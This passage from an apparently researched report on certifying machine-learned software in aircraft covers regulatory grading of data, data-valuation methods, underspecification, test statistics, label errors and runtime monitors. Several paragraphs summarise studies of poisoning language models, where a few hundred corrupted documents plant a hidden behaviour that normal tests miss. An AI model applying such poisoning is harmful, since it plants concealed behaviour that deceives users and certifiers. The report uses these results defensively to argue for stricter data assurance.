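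Article 10 does not directly bind aircraft makers on either date. Aviation law is in Section B of Annex I, and only a few provisions of the Act apply to products under that section. The amendments also moved machinery there. Article 108 instead requires EU lawmakers to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules on AI safety components. Article 10 therefore affects aviation through EASA's proposals. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, link the agency's objective on unfair bias to the article's duty to examine data for bias.

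### US guidance on medicines grades the model's role

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality to support regulatory decisions. Under the draft, a developer first states the question to answer and the model's role in answering it. The developer then judges the model's risk from its influence (how much its output counts relative to other evidence) and the consequences of a wrong decision.

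One of the FDA's examples is a trial of a medicine that can cause a life-threatening reaction. A model is used to decide which participants need monitoring in hospital and which can go home. Its influence is high because nothing else informs the decision, and the consequence is high because someone could have the reaction at home. In another example, a camera system uses a model to check how full the vials of an injectable medicine are. A wrong volume could also harm patients, but the factory independently measures a sample from each batch, so the model has less influence and poses less risk.

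Developers then provide more evidence about data for riskier models. They describe the training data and the "tuning" data, the FDA's term for what machine-learning engineers call validation data. They explain why these data are relevant and reliable, and show that the test data are independent.

The FDA's two measures resemble those behind a DSAL, which combines severity with factors such as dependency and detection. But the FDA applies them to the model, so "influence" means the model's effect on a decision, not a data set's effect on the model. In the hospital example, the records of the few patients who had the reaction probably matter far more than those of the many who did not, but both groups come under a single high rating.

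### Road vehicles: separate analysis, shared grade

ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Of the texts compared here, it comes closest to treating a data set as a product in its own right. Developers write requirements for the data set, design it, build it, verify and validate it, and maintain it. They also carry out a safety analysis of how shortcomings in the data could lead to unsafe behaviour. For the runway camera, such an analysis would single out the fog images.

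The grade comes from another standard, ISO 26262, which the specification adapts for AI. Developers rate each hazard by severity, by exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) and by how easily people could control it. These ratings determine one of four automotive safety integrity levels, from A to D, where D is the strictest, the reverse of aviation's order. Developers then assign the hazard's level to the requirements that address it.

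Applying these levels to data sets could rank the sets in the wrong order. A hazard with the worst ratings for severity and control gets level D if it can arise during more than 10% of driving time, but level B if it arises only in fog, during less than 1% of driving time. Fog data would therefore receive less rigour than clear-weather data, whereas the DSAL method gave the rare-weather images the highest grade. A car can hit a pedestrian in any weather, so developers would normally give the whole detection function the highest level that applies, and all its data would share that level.

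### What each regime grades

| Regime | What receives the grade | Measure | Effect on evidence about data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | The item containing the model | Assurance level, from the severity of failure; also AI level, from the system's authority | Three of eight data objectives appear optional at the lowest levels; data sets may be less independent |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 (proposed) | The AI-based system | Its authority and its effect on safety | Assurance adjusts to the system; no separate grade for data sets in EASA's account |
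| AI Act, Article 10 | The AI system | High-risk or not | The same duties for training, validation and test data, or none under this article |
| FDA draft on medicines | The model in a stated role | Its influence on a decision and the consequence of a wrong one | More evidence about all the model's data as the risk rises |
| ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 | Hazards and the safety requirements that address them | Severity, exposure and controllability | Each data set gets its own requirements and safety analysis, but the grade comes from the vehicle function |

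## Can a data set's importance be measured from its effect on the model?

Regulators leave developers to rank their own data sets, and a data safety assurance level (DSAL) depends on judgement, so two assessors can disagree and neither can prove the other wrong. Measuring a data set's effect on the model might settle some of these disagreements. If a developer retrains the runway camera's network without the fog images and the network starts missing deer, the fog images clearly matter. Researchers have several ways to measure such effects, but they developed them mainly to explain models' mistakes or to pay people fairly for their data, so someone needs to check whether the methods are suitable for safety.

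### Removing data and retraining

The simplest measure is leave-one-out influence. Let V be the score of a model trained on a given collection of data, for example its accuracy on the test set. Then

influence of data set *i* = V(all the data) − V(all the data except *i*).

If the network scores 92% when trained with the fog images and 80% when trained without them, their influence is 12 percentage points. Measuring influence this way takes one extra training run per data set, which is feasible for four training sets but not for a million separate images.

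Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them from statistics to modern machine learning and showed that they could help to find errors in data sets. In plain notation, the effect of removing a training image *z* on the network's loss for a test image *q* is roughly

gᵩ · H⁻¹g_z / n.

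Here g_z lists how the loss on the training image would change if each weight moved slightly, and gᵩ does the same for the test image. H describes how the average training loss curves as the weights move, and n is the number of training images. Multiplying g_z by the inverse of H and dividing by n estimates how the weights would shift without the training image. Multiplying that shift by gᵩ gives the estimated change in the test image's loss. A positive result means the test image's loss would rise without the training image, so the training image was helping.

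Suppose a model with a single weight learns the average of 100 temperature readings by minimising half the squared error, which makes H equal to 1. The average is 10, including one reading mistyped as 110. The formula predicts that removing this reading will lower the average by (110 − 10)/100, or 1.00. The actual fall is 100/99, or about 1.01.

The estimate is much worse for large groups. Suppose half of the readings average 20 and the other half average 0. Removing the higher half lowers the overall average from 10 to 0, but the 50 individual estimates add up to a fall of only 5. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) warns that such estimates can be inaccurate for groups, because removing many examples can change the weights a lot. It proposes a correction that improved the estimates for linear models. Grading concerns whole data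 sets, so a developer with only a few of them should retrain the network rather than add up estimates for single images.

### Two copies of the same images

Even exact retraining can mislead if data sets overlap. Suppose data set A contains clear-weather images, B contains the same images bought from another supplier, and C contains fog images. The accuracy figures below are made up, for a test where guessing is right half the time.

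| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A, B, or A and B | 80% |
| C | 74% |
| A and C, B and C, or all three | 92% |

Removing only A doesn't change accuracy because B is still there, and removing only B doesn't change it because A is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives A and B zero points each and C 12 points. A developer who discarded both A and B because each scored zero would see accuracy fall from 92% to 74%.

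Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, avoid this problem with Data Shapley, which adapts a method from game theory for dividing a joint reward among players. It averages the gain from adding a data set to every combination of the others. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, write the formula for whole data sets, which in plain notation is

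value of *i* = (1/n) × sum over every S of [V(S with *i*) − V(S)] / (number of combinations the size of S).

Here n is the number of data sets, and S runs through every combination of the other data sets, including none. The developer gets the same answer by adding the data sets in every possible order and averaging the gain from each one over all the orders.

| Order of adding | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
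|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 18 | 0 | 24 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 18 | 24 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **13** | **13** | **16** |

The duplicates now share the credit equally. The three values add up to 42 points, the whole improvement from 50% to 92%, while the leave-one-out figures add up to only 12 points.

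Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula by showing that it is the only one, up to a constant multiplier, that meets three conditions. Data that never change the score get a value of zero, data that always contribute equally get equal values, and if the score is a sum of separate scores, each value is the sum of the values computed from those scores.

These conditions are about fair division of credit, which can be a poor guide to safety. If the developer deletes B, the value of A rises from 13 to 24 even though A is unchanged. A developer could therefore make a data set look less important by copying it. The supplier of A could also profit by selling it twice, since the two copies together are worth 26 points instead of 24, while the fog images drop from 18 to 16. Anyone who uses these values should remove duplicates first.

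An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of data sets, and the number of combinations doubles with each data set. The runway camera's four training sets have 16 combinations, including the empty one, so the calculation takes 15 training runs, which is practical for many developers. When Ghorbani and Zou tried to value the patient records from 22 British health centres, an exact calculation would have needed more than four million runs, so they added the data in a sample of random orders and stopped each time the remaining gains became small.

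In that trial, the records from Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Ghorbani and Zou suspect this was because age, the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, did not distinguish healthy from diagnosed patients there. A negative value is a good reason to inspect a data set, but it doesn't justify deleting it. If patients in Nottingham differ from the rest, a model meant for use there needs their records.

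### How far can an assessor trust the estimates?

Estimates for single examples are still useful for finding which of a million images caused the network to miss a deer. The theory behind these estimates assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which seldom happens with neural networks. Chance also makes the effect harder to estimate, because two networks trained on the same data can differ if their initial weights or the order of the images differ.

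In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed chance from training by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data. They then calculated influence through the whole training process instead of approximating it at the end. To test the method, they removed random 1% samples of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for existing methods, and 0.97 for a language model with two billion parameters, where existing methods did no better than guessing.

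This is a large advance, and the records that Gariel and colleagues want developers to keep, including random seeds, would make MAGIC easier to apply. But MAGIC works only if small changes to the data have smooth effects on training, so some developers would have to modify their training procedure. Removing a random 1% of the data is also a much gentler change than removing every foggy image, and MAGIC still extrapolates from tiny changes.

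These methods can be tested on whether they predict the effect of a deletion, and also on whether the examples they rank highest relate to the behaviour in question. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the cases in which only the model trained on those sentences had learned the pattern or fact, and checked whether three influence methods identified those sentences.

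On average they did, but the results varied widely. In the largest models, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the right pattern when it was a phrase like "there are few cars". For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the best figure was 35%. Many of the misses were related to the target, such as "the boy hurt his knee". Sindlinger and colleagues used one type of model and trained each version once, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for a runway camera. Their results still give an assessor reason to treat a list of influential images as leads to confirm by retraining without those images.

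That confirmation can take a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar in language models, needed about 5,700 GPU-hours for retraining, or nearly eight months on one graphics processor. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours for their whole project, including failed runs. Calculating values while the model trains takes less computation. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), the more precise version of that method roughly doubled the training time of a small language model.

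Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports a claim about the data. An assessor should therefore have the developer commit to a method before seeing any results, as with the rules for calculating a DSAL.

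### The answer depends on the score

Every formula above contains V, so someone has to choose what to score. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) stresses that a data set's value always depends on the chosen score and on the weight given to combinations of each size.

Overall accuracy is a bad measure of a data set's importance to safety, because it can obscure the effect of data about rare conditions. Suppose 1% of the test images are foggy, and adding foggy images to the training data cuts the network's error rate on those test images from 40% to 10%. Accuracy on the foggy test images rises by 30 points, but overall accuracy rises by only 0.3 points, which could easily be lost in the random variation between training runs.

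Ghorbani and Zou's third condition, that values add up across test images, offers a way round this. The developer can calculate values separately for fog, snow and clear weather, then weight each one by the harm that a miss would cause in that weather. The result would be much closer to what a certifier wants to know, but choosing the weights would require the judgement about severity that the calculation was meant to avoid.

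Measured importance also depends on the quality of the test images. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added noise to the data used for scoring in a nearest-neighbour version of Data Shapley. The values of the training examples shrank towards zero, although neither the training data nor the model had changed. A carelessly prepared test set could therefore make an important training set look unimportant.

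### Size is a poor guide to importance

A data set's importance depends only partly on its size. Tamine and colleagues show mathematically that, when many sources contribute data, the Shapley value of one source is roughly the product of its size, how usefully its data differ from everyone else's, and a factor that is the same for sources of any size. A thousand unusual images can therefore matter as much as ten thousand ordinary ones if they are ten times as useful by this measure. The result assumes that the score changes smoothly with the mix of data and that the other sources come from a common population, so it cannot replace retraining when there are only four data sets.

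The effect of harmful data can be even less proportional to its quantity. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding a fixed number of deliberately corrupted documents to each training set. With 250 such documents, all the models learned an unwanted behaviour, even though the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Adding only 100 was not enough to produce the behaviour. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar effect.

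These numbers make percentage limits on errors look unsafe for large data sets. The largest model trained on about 155 million documents, assuming they were all as long as the corrupted ones. Aviation's old limit for routine navigation data, one corrupted item in 1,000, would allow 155,000 corrupted documents, about 600 times the 250 it took to change the model. The limit for essential data would allow about 1,500. Only the limit for critical data, one in 100 million, would allow fewer than 250.

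Someone had designed those documents to have an effect. 250 scattered labelling mistakes would probably matter much less, because they pull the network in different directions. A systematic mistake, such as one contractor misreading the rule for labelling obstacles in fog, is more worrying, and a certifier would want to limit the number of such errors as well as their share of the data.

The importance of data sets is also not additive, because one data set can change the effect of another. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of corrupted data. One experiment with a small language model used a harmless unwanted behaviour, answering in German. Training on 5,000 corrupted examples alone did not produce it. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind made the model answer in German 72% of the time in the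 circumstances that the corruption targeted. Longer training did not explain the change, and clean examples alone had no effect.

Neither measure of influence works well in this case. Leave-one-out assigns the full 72 points to each data set, because removing either one removes the behaviour, so the two scores add up to twice the actual effect. Data Shapley assigns 36 points to each, which attributes half of the effect to data with nothing wrong with them.

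Clarke and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where adding 9,000 correctly labelled images raised the rate of a particular error from 9.8% to 60.5%. They suggest that the contrast with clean examples helps the model learn what is distinctive about the corrupted ones. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the corrupted data, and unrelated clean data did not produce it. All their models were small. The amount of corrupted data also mattered, since one model learned the behaviour without any clean data once it had enough corrupted examples.

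A developer therefore can't clear a data set by training a model on that set alone, and should repeat the check on the final mixture whenever a new set is added. Inspecting the content is not enough either, because training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

### When the measurement and the grade disagree

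Measured influence and DSAL differ most clearly for the test set. Removing it would not change the model's weights, so its influence on the model is zero, yet it had a DSAL of 3 in the single-seat aircraft. A developer who graded data only by measured influence would take the least care over the test set, even though they need the model's score on it to calculate every other data set's influence.

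For training data, a disagreement between the measured effect and the assigned rating can be useful. The purchased pretraining photographs received a modest DSAL because of a single Low rating, for proximity to an accident. If the developer replaced them with another general collection, retrained several times, and found that the network missed twice as many obstacles in fog, the assessor would have to explain that result to defend the Low rating.

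A low measurement should not lower a grade so readily. If removing the fog images makes no difference, the network may have learned the same things from the synthetic fog, as it did from the duplicate in the example above. The network may also have failed to learn from the fog images, or the test set may contain too few foggy scenes to show a difference. The developer can investigate by removing the real and synthetic images together and by testing on more foggy scenes. Until then, a result of zero is a reason to examine more closely the data that the risk assessment identified as critical.

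Corrupted data are another reason for caution. The models that Souly and colleagues trained behaved normally except in the circumstances the corruption targeted, so an ordinary test would probably have shown almost no influence from the 250 corrupted documents.

A developer also needs grades before collecting and labelling the data, when there is no trained network to measure. After training, the developer can use influence as a check, for instance to decide which labels to review again or which ratings to reopen. However, the developer cannot measure the influence of images missing from the data set, because there is nothing to remove. If the data set has no images of deer in snow, for example, the developer has to learn from the hazard analysis that they are missing.

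## How much does good data prove about the trained system?

The main objection to certifying software through its data is that the data can meet every requirement and the network can still be unsafe. The runway developer might collect the missing images of deer in snow and correct every label, and the network could still be unsafe for three reasons. The same data can produce networks that behave differently, conditions in service can differ from those in the tests, and developers can seldom run enough tests to show a failure rate as low as safety requires.

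### Fifty networks from the same data

The one-neuron network could learn either of two behaviours from the same two correctly labelled landings. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in full-sized networks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

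In one experiment, researchers trained a standard image classifier 50 times, changing only the random initial weights. On ordinary test images the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so a developer would have treated them as interchangeable. On heavily pixelated copies of the images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A larger network, pretrained on many more images, reached 55.5% on the pixelated images, but its accuracy on low-contrast images still varied more than ten times as much as its accuracy on ordinary ones.

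D'Amour and colleagues saw something similar in ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. They diverged because the training data did not determine how to classify such images. If biased data had been the cause, all ten should have gone wrong in the same way.

Later work shows that the problem persists. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times from identical starting weights, changing only the random seed. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings like those used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection, where the run with the best held-out score did worst.

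When Ginjala and colleagues roughly doubled the training data and included more difficult speech, the choice of seed mattered less on most measures. But going from 100 to 460 hours of the same kind of clean speech had made the results vary more. Variety may therefore matter more than quantity, though their attempt to separate the two was inconclusive.

A certifier can still approve a fixed model despite underspecification, because it can test the exact weights that will fly. But the results do not carry over to the next version. If the developer retrains on the same approved data with a new seed, the new network may behave differently in fog, so someone has to test it again. Seed variation also makes it harder to show that an update is an improvement. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, a 2025 paper on medical imaging, calculates that this variation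 increases the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

A developer can make some use of this problem by training several copies of the network and looking for conditions in which they disagree. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, pairs of classifiers disagreed on 16% of ordinary test photographs, but on 51% of photographs showing objects in unusual settings. If ten runway networks disagreed mainly about deer in snow, the developer would know to collect more images of deer in snow next.

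### Conditions change after the test

The test set can also differ from the conditions where the network operates. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small runway detector on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 more, all of different runways. Judged by a strict standard for locating the runway, it made an error on 20% of the test images. When they altered the same images to imitate fog, glare, blur and sensor noise, every alteration raised the error rate, from 24% in light fog to 82% with heavy noise. They built the detector to try out monitors, so these figures don't indicate how a finished product would perform.

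Such changes break an assumption stated in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report from a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft. According to the report, any guarantee drawn from test results requires the development data and the images encountered in service to be independent random samples from the same operating conditions.

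It is hard to foresee what a test set should contain. In one example, an aircraft detector mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. The error could have occurred even if every helicopter image was correctly labelled, and a test set without traffic cones would not have revealed it.

### Three thousand tests for one in a thousand

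Suppose the test conditions do match those in service, and the network passes every test. If its true probability of failure is *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure probability still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This rule made it impractical to check labels to aviation's old limit for critical data, and it applies just as strictly here.

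Durand and colleagues reproduce aviation's limits on failure, which run from roughly 1 in 1,000 per flight hour at level D to 1 in a billion at level A. For their runway detector, at level C, they chose a limit of 1 in 10,000 per approach. Xwing's cargo airline made about 400 flights a week, so if each flight supplied one approach, testing the detector on 10,000 approaches would take about 25 weeks.

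| Failure rate to rule out | Where aviation uses it | Failure-free tests needed | Time at 400 approaches a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Level D | 3,000 | 7.5 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | Level C, Xwing's runway detector | 30,000 | 17 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | Level C, general limit | 300,000 | 14 years |
| 1 in 10 million | Level B | 30 million | 1,400 years |
| 1 in a billion | Level A | 3 billion | 144,000 years |

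A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. If the developer retrains the network to fix the failure, the count starts again from zero, because the old results came from different weights.

The tests must also be independent, and images seldom are. Durand and colleagues held back 3,488 images for testing, all from nine flights. If a network got every image right and the developer counted each one as an independent test, the rule would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,160. But images from one approach show the same runway in the same light. If each flight counts as one independent test, nine successes rule out only failure rates above 28%. The 2022 paper *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* warns that ignoring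 even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce "dangerously optimistic" claims.

Durand and colleagues used an algorithm to choose informative approaches to simulate, rather than relying on counting images. The algorithm fits a simple model to the results, and the model estimates the failure rate over the whole operating domain. For their example, they stopped the algorithm early, after 33 simulated approaches, with an estimate of 5.8 failures in 1,000. The method needs far fewer runs, but 33 runs alone cannot support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000. That claim depends on the simulator and the fitted model being right, and Durand and colleagues propose checking both with real flights.

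### Can good data reduce the number of tests?

A certifier who has reviewed the data already has some evidence about the trained system, so it seems reasonable to ask for fewer tests. Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier beliefs with new evidence, gives a way to estimate how many tests this could save. Suppose the review leaves the certifier 90% sure that the network fails on only 1 approach in 100,000.

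If a bad network would fail on 1 in 1,000 approaches, 3,000 approaches without a failure raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 99.4%, because a bad network would probably have failed by then. That takes a hundredth of the tests in the table. But if a bad network would be only slightly worse than a good one, failing on 2 in 100,000, the same 3,000 approaches raise confidence only to 90.3%. The saving therefore depends on how bad the network would be if the review had missed something, and the assessor can't learn that from the review.

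In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) handle this uncertainty by considering a collection of starting beliefs and using the worst result. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) applied a similarly cautious method to nuclear plants and self-driving cars. They found that unless an assessor has enough confidence before testing begins, even a long run of successes eventually makes the assessor less sure that the system is reliable enough. One possible explanation is that a long run of successes may also mean the tests were too alike.

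Evidence about data could supply some of that initial confidence, which is probably the best argument for considering it alongside tests. An assessor who has read the labelling rules and checked a sample of fog images has good reason to have more confidence in the network, but no established calculation converts those checks into a figure such as 90%.

### A perfect score against wrong labels

So far the arithmetic has assumed that the test labels are right. If the network gives a wrong answer, either the label is right and the test exposes the mistake, or the label is wrong too and the test may miss it. Therefore

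true failure rate ≤ rate of disagreement with the labels + share of wrong labels.

Suppose a network agrees with all 3,000 test labels, but 1% of the labels are wrong. The developer can then claim a failure rate below 1.1%, instead of the 0.1% that perfect labels would support. More tests with labels of that quality cannot bring the claim below 1%. The labels also have to be checked. If reviewers check *m* labels and find no errors, the combined limit on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure is 3/*n* + 3/*m*, at 90% confidence because either estimate could be wrong. A claim of 1 in 1,000 then needs about 6,000 tests and 6,000 checked labels.

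Real test sets contain many labelling errors. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four widely used image collections, with at least 11 people judging each object. In KITTI, a collection of street scenes for research on self-driving cars, they found 961 objects that the original labels left out, equal to 2.4% of those labels. This count includes only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the annotators largely agreed. Of the original labels, 5.5% had badly placed boxes and 1.2% had the wrong class.

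A detector that reproduced KITTI's 39,597 original labels exactly would appear, by the 3/*n* rule, to make fewer than one mistake per 13,000 objects, but it would actually miss about one object in 42. Some of the missing objects may be in areas that KITTI's makers deliberately left unlabelled. Those omissions wouldn't be labelling mistakes, but the detector would still miss any pedestrians there.

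Label errors can also make a network look worse than it is. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that about 12% of the original validation labels in ImageNet, the best-known image-classification data set, are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a 2026 study of difficult vision tests, attributes roughly a third to a half of the best models' apparent errors to mislabelled images.

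Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than scattered ones, because a contractor who misreads the rule for fog may make the same mistake in both the training and the test images. The network then learns the mistake, and its wrong answers are scored as correct. Letting the network suggest labels for its own test set carries a similar risk. Penquitt and colleagues found that people tended to accept a suggested class when they were unsure. This tendency was clear in some of the data sets but barely present in KITTI.

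Having a separate team label the test set helps, but that team can't see a deer in thick fog either. For the most important cases, it is safer to get the label from something other than the image. For example, airport staff could put dummy animals on a closed runway and record their positions.

### What the theory guarantees

Generalisation bounds are little help in deciding how many images to collect for a deep network, but a certifier might still hope to use them as a guarantee. EASA and Daedalean explored the idea in their first joint report, published in 2020, and Cima and colleagues give the guarantee in this form:

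average error in service < average error measured in development + ε.

Here ε is the margin for images the network has never seen. The guarantee holds only if conditions in service match those in the data, so it does not cover unfamiliar weather. It also concerns an average, so a network that always fails in fog could still meet it. Cima and colleagues accept that developers must look separately for such systematic errors, and either correct the training data or deal with those conditions in another way.

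The margin is usually far too wide. By the MLEAP contractors' formula, reducing it to 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about a billion examples for a network with a complexity of 1,000. Even with a complexity of zero, the formula requires 3 million examples, a thousand times as many as the 3,000 failure-free tests. It requires more because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, and because the formula doesn't take the absence of failures into account.

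Researchers have since found tighter bounds for large networks, many of a type called PAC-Bayes. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes these as the error on the training data plus a measure of complexity, which depends on how surprising the trained network is, given expectations fixed before training. Compressing the network is one way to keep this measure small, since a network with a short description counts as less surprising. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this method to very large language models by describing only how further training changed a pretrained model's weights.

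A "non-vacuous" bound only has to rule something out, so a guarantee of less than 40% error would qualify. *Position* (2025), a critique of such measures, also questions what the tightest compression bounds measure. In the bounds it examined, most of the total came from errors that the compression itself introduced, and the complexity term barely changed as the training set grew. A certifier would learn more from a few thousand independent approaches than from any of these bounds.

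### A smaller promise

If the evidence can't support a broad claim, the developer can make a narrower one. Durand and colleagues trained their detector on runways at all 65 airports that Xwing's airline served, and at the alternate airports for diverted flights. They call this "healthy overfitting", because a network trained on every runway it will encounter has less to generalise. They also suggest switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, which in their example would bring the estimated failure rate within the limit of 1 in 10,000.

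Narrowing the domain makes surprises less likely, but the developer still needs 30,000 failure-free approaches to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by testing. If test failures prompted the new limits, the final test also needs new data. The aircraft also has to detect when it is outside the limits. This is easy for distance, which other instruments measure, but harder for fog thickness.

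### Monitors that detect unfamiliar images

Dario and colleagues added three monitors to their runway detector. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path. The second checks whether the image's brightness, colour saturation, texture and number of edges are within the usual range of the training data. The third compares values inside the network with those it produced for training images in which it located the runway correctly.

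On the unaltered test images, the three monitors together caught 48% of the faulty results, but they also rejected correct results on 31% of all images. In total, the aircraft would lose its runway detector on about four images out of ten. The detector's error rate fell only slightly, from 20.2% without monitors to 17.7% on the images they accepted.

The second monitor did better on altered images, which it was designed to recognise. In the heaviest fog it stopped nearly all the faulty results, but it did so by rejecting 95% of the images. That is acceptable if the pilot has another way to find the runway, but an airline that bought the camera for use in fog might get little benefit from it. With one moderate kind of blur, the same monitor caught fewer than one in six of the faulty results. Both the monitors and the detector are simple, and Dario and colleagues consider the monitors inadequate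 for safety-critical use. The US project on airborne machine learning, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, recommends more research on real-time monitoring.

Cima and colleagues consider it essential to detect unfamiliar images, because their guarantee applies only to familiar ones. But they argue that a well-assured monitor cannot make up for a poorly assured network. Even a perfect monitor would only reveal how often the network fails. Recognising danger may also be as hard as the network's own task, and a safe fallback may not exist. A taxiing aircraft can stop, for example, but stopping on a runway is dangerous.

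### Claims about the whole aircraft

Certifiers ultimately care whether the aircraft is safe, and Durand and colleagues argue that safety is a property of the whole system rather than of any one part. In their system, other software checks that the runway corners the detector finds are geometrically plausible and compares the result with satellite navigation and the instrument landing system. Because of these checks, the network can fail much more often than the aircraft.

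Testing two sensors separately does not show how often both will fail on the same approach. Suppose a camera fails on 1 approach in 10,000 and a separate sensor on 1 in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together on 1 approach in a billion. But suppose fog causes many of the camera's failures and also affects the other sensor, so that it fails on 1 in 100 of the approaches where the camera does. Both then fail together on 1 approach in a million, which is a thousand times more often.

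The same mistake is possible with successive images from one camera, because errors in them may not be independent. If they were, a network that misses an obstacle in 1 image out of 100 would miss it in five successive images only once in 10 billion times. Cima and colleagues point out that an error is more likely to repeat when the network is working in conditions for which it had little training data. For example, a network that misses a deer in one image because of fog may miss it in all five.

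### Where data evidence could carry the case

How much evidence is enough at each assurance level remains an open question. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) at NASA list the evidence they consider necessary, including evidence that data are representative, relevant, complete and accurate, but leave for later what would be sufficient for a given criticality. The arithmetic above allows a rough judgement of what is sufficient.

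At level D, data could provide most of the evidence for certification. A single airline could record a few thousand independent approaches, and reviewers can check that many labels. The developer would still need ordinary assurance for the software that trains and runs the network, but the test set could show directly that the network fails rarely enough.

Level C is the difficult case. A fleet could collect 30,000 approaches by running the camera while pilots ignore its output, but fewer than 1 in 10,000 labels could be wrong, a far lower error rate than KITTI's. Meeting the general limit of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 approaches. Data evidence could be the largest part of the argument for a network with a narrow operating domain, but only if other instruments keep the network's mistakes from becoming dangerous.

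Demonstrating levels B and A would take too many tests to be practical. Nobody runs three billion tests on conventional level A software either. Certifiers accept it largely because of how developers wrote and checked it, so they might accept a network because of how developers collected and checked its data. However, a reviewer can trace a conventional requirement all the way to the code, but can trace a network's requirement only as far as the images. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers were all trained on the same images, and a review of those images could not have predicted which of the 50 would perform best on pixelated images.

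## How does the approach compare with other ways to certify learned software?

Evidence about data is not enough on its own for certification at the higher assurance levels. Other methods rely more on existing standards, the design of the whole system, a structured argument or an overall score. Researchers have tried most of these methods on worked examples.

### Existing standards with small additions

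Developers and certifiers already know DO-178C, and if a network could meet it in its current form, nobody would have to wait for new rules. Dmitriev and colleagues argued that this is possible at level D. They then tried it on a detector of airport signs, as Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*.

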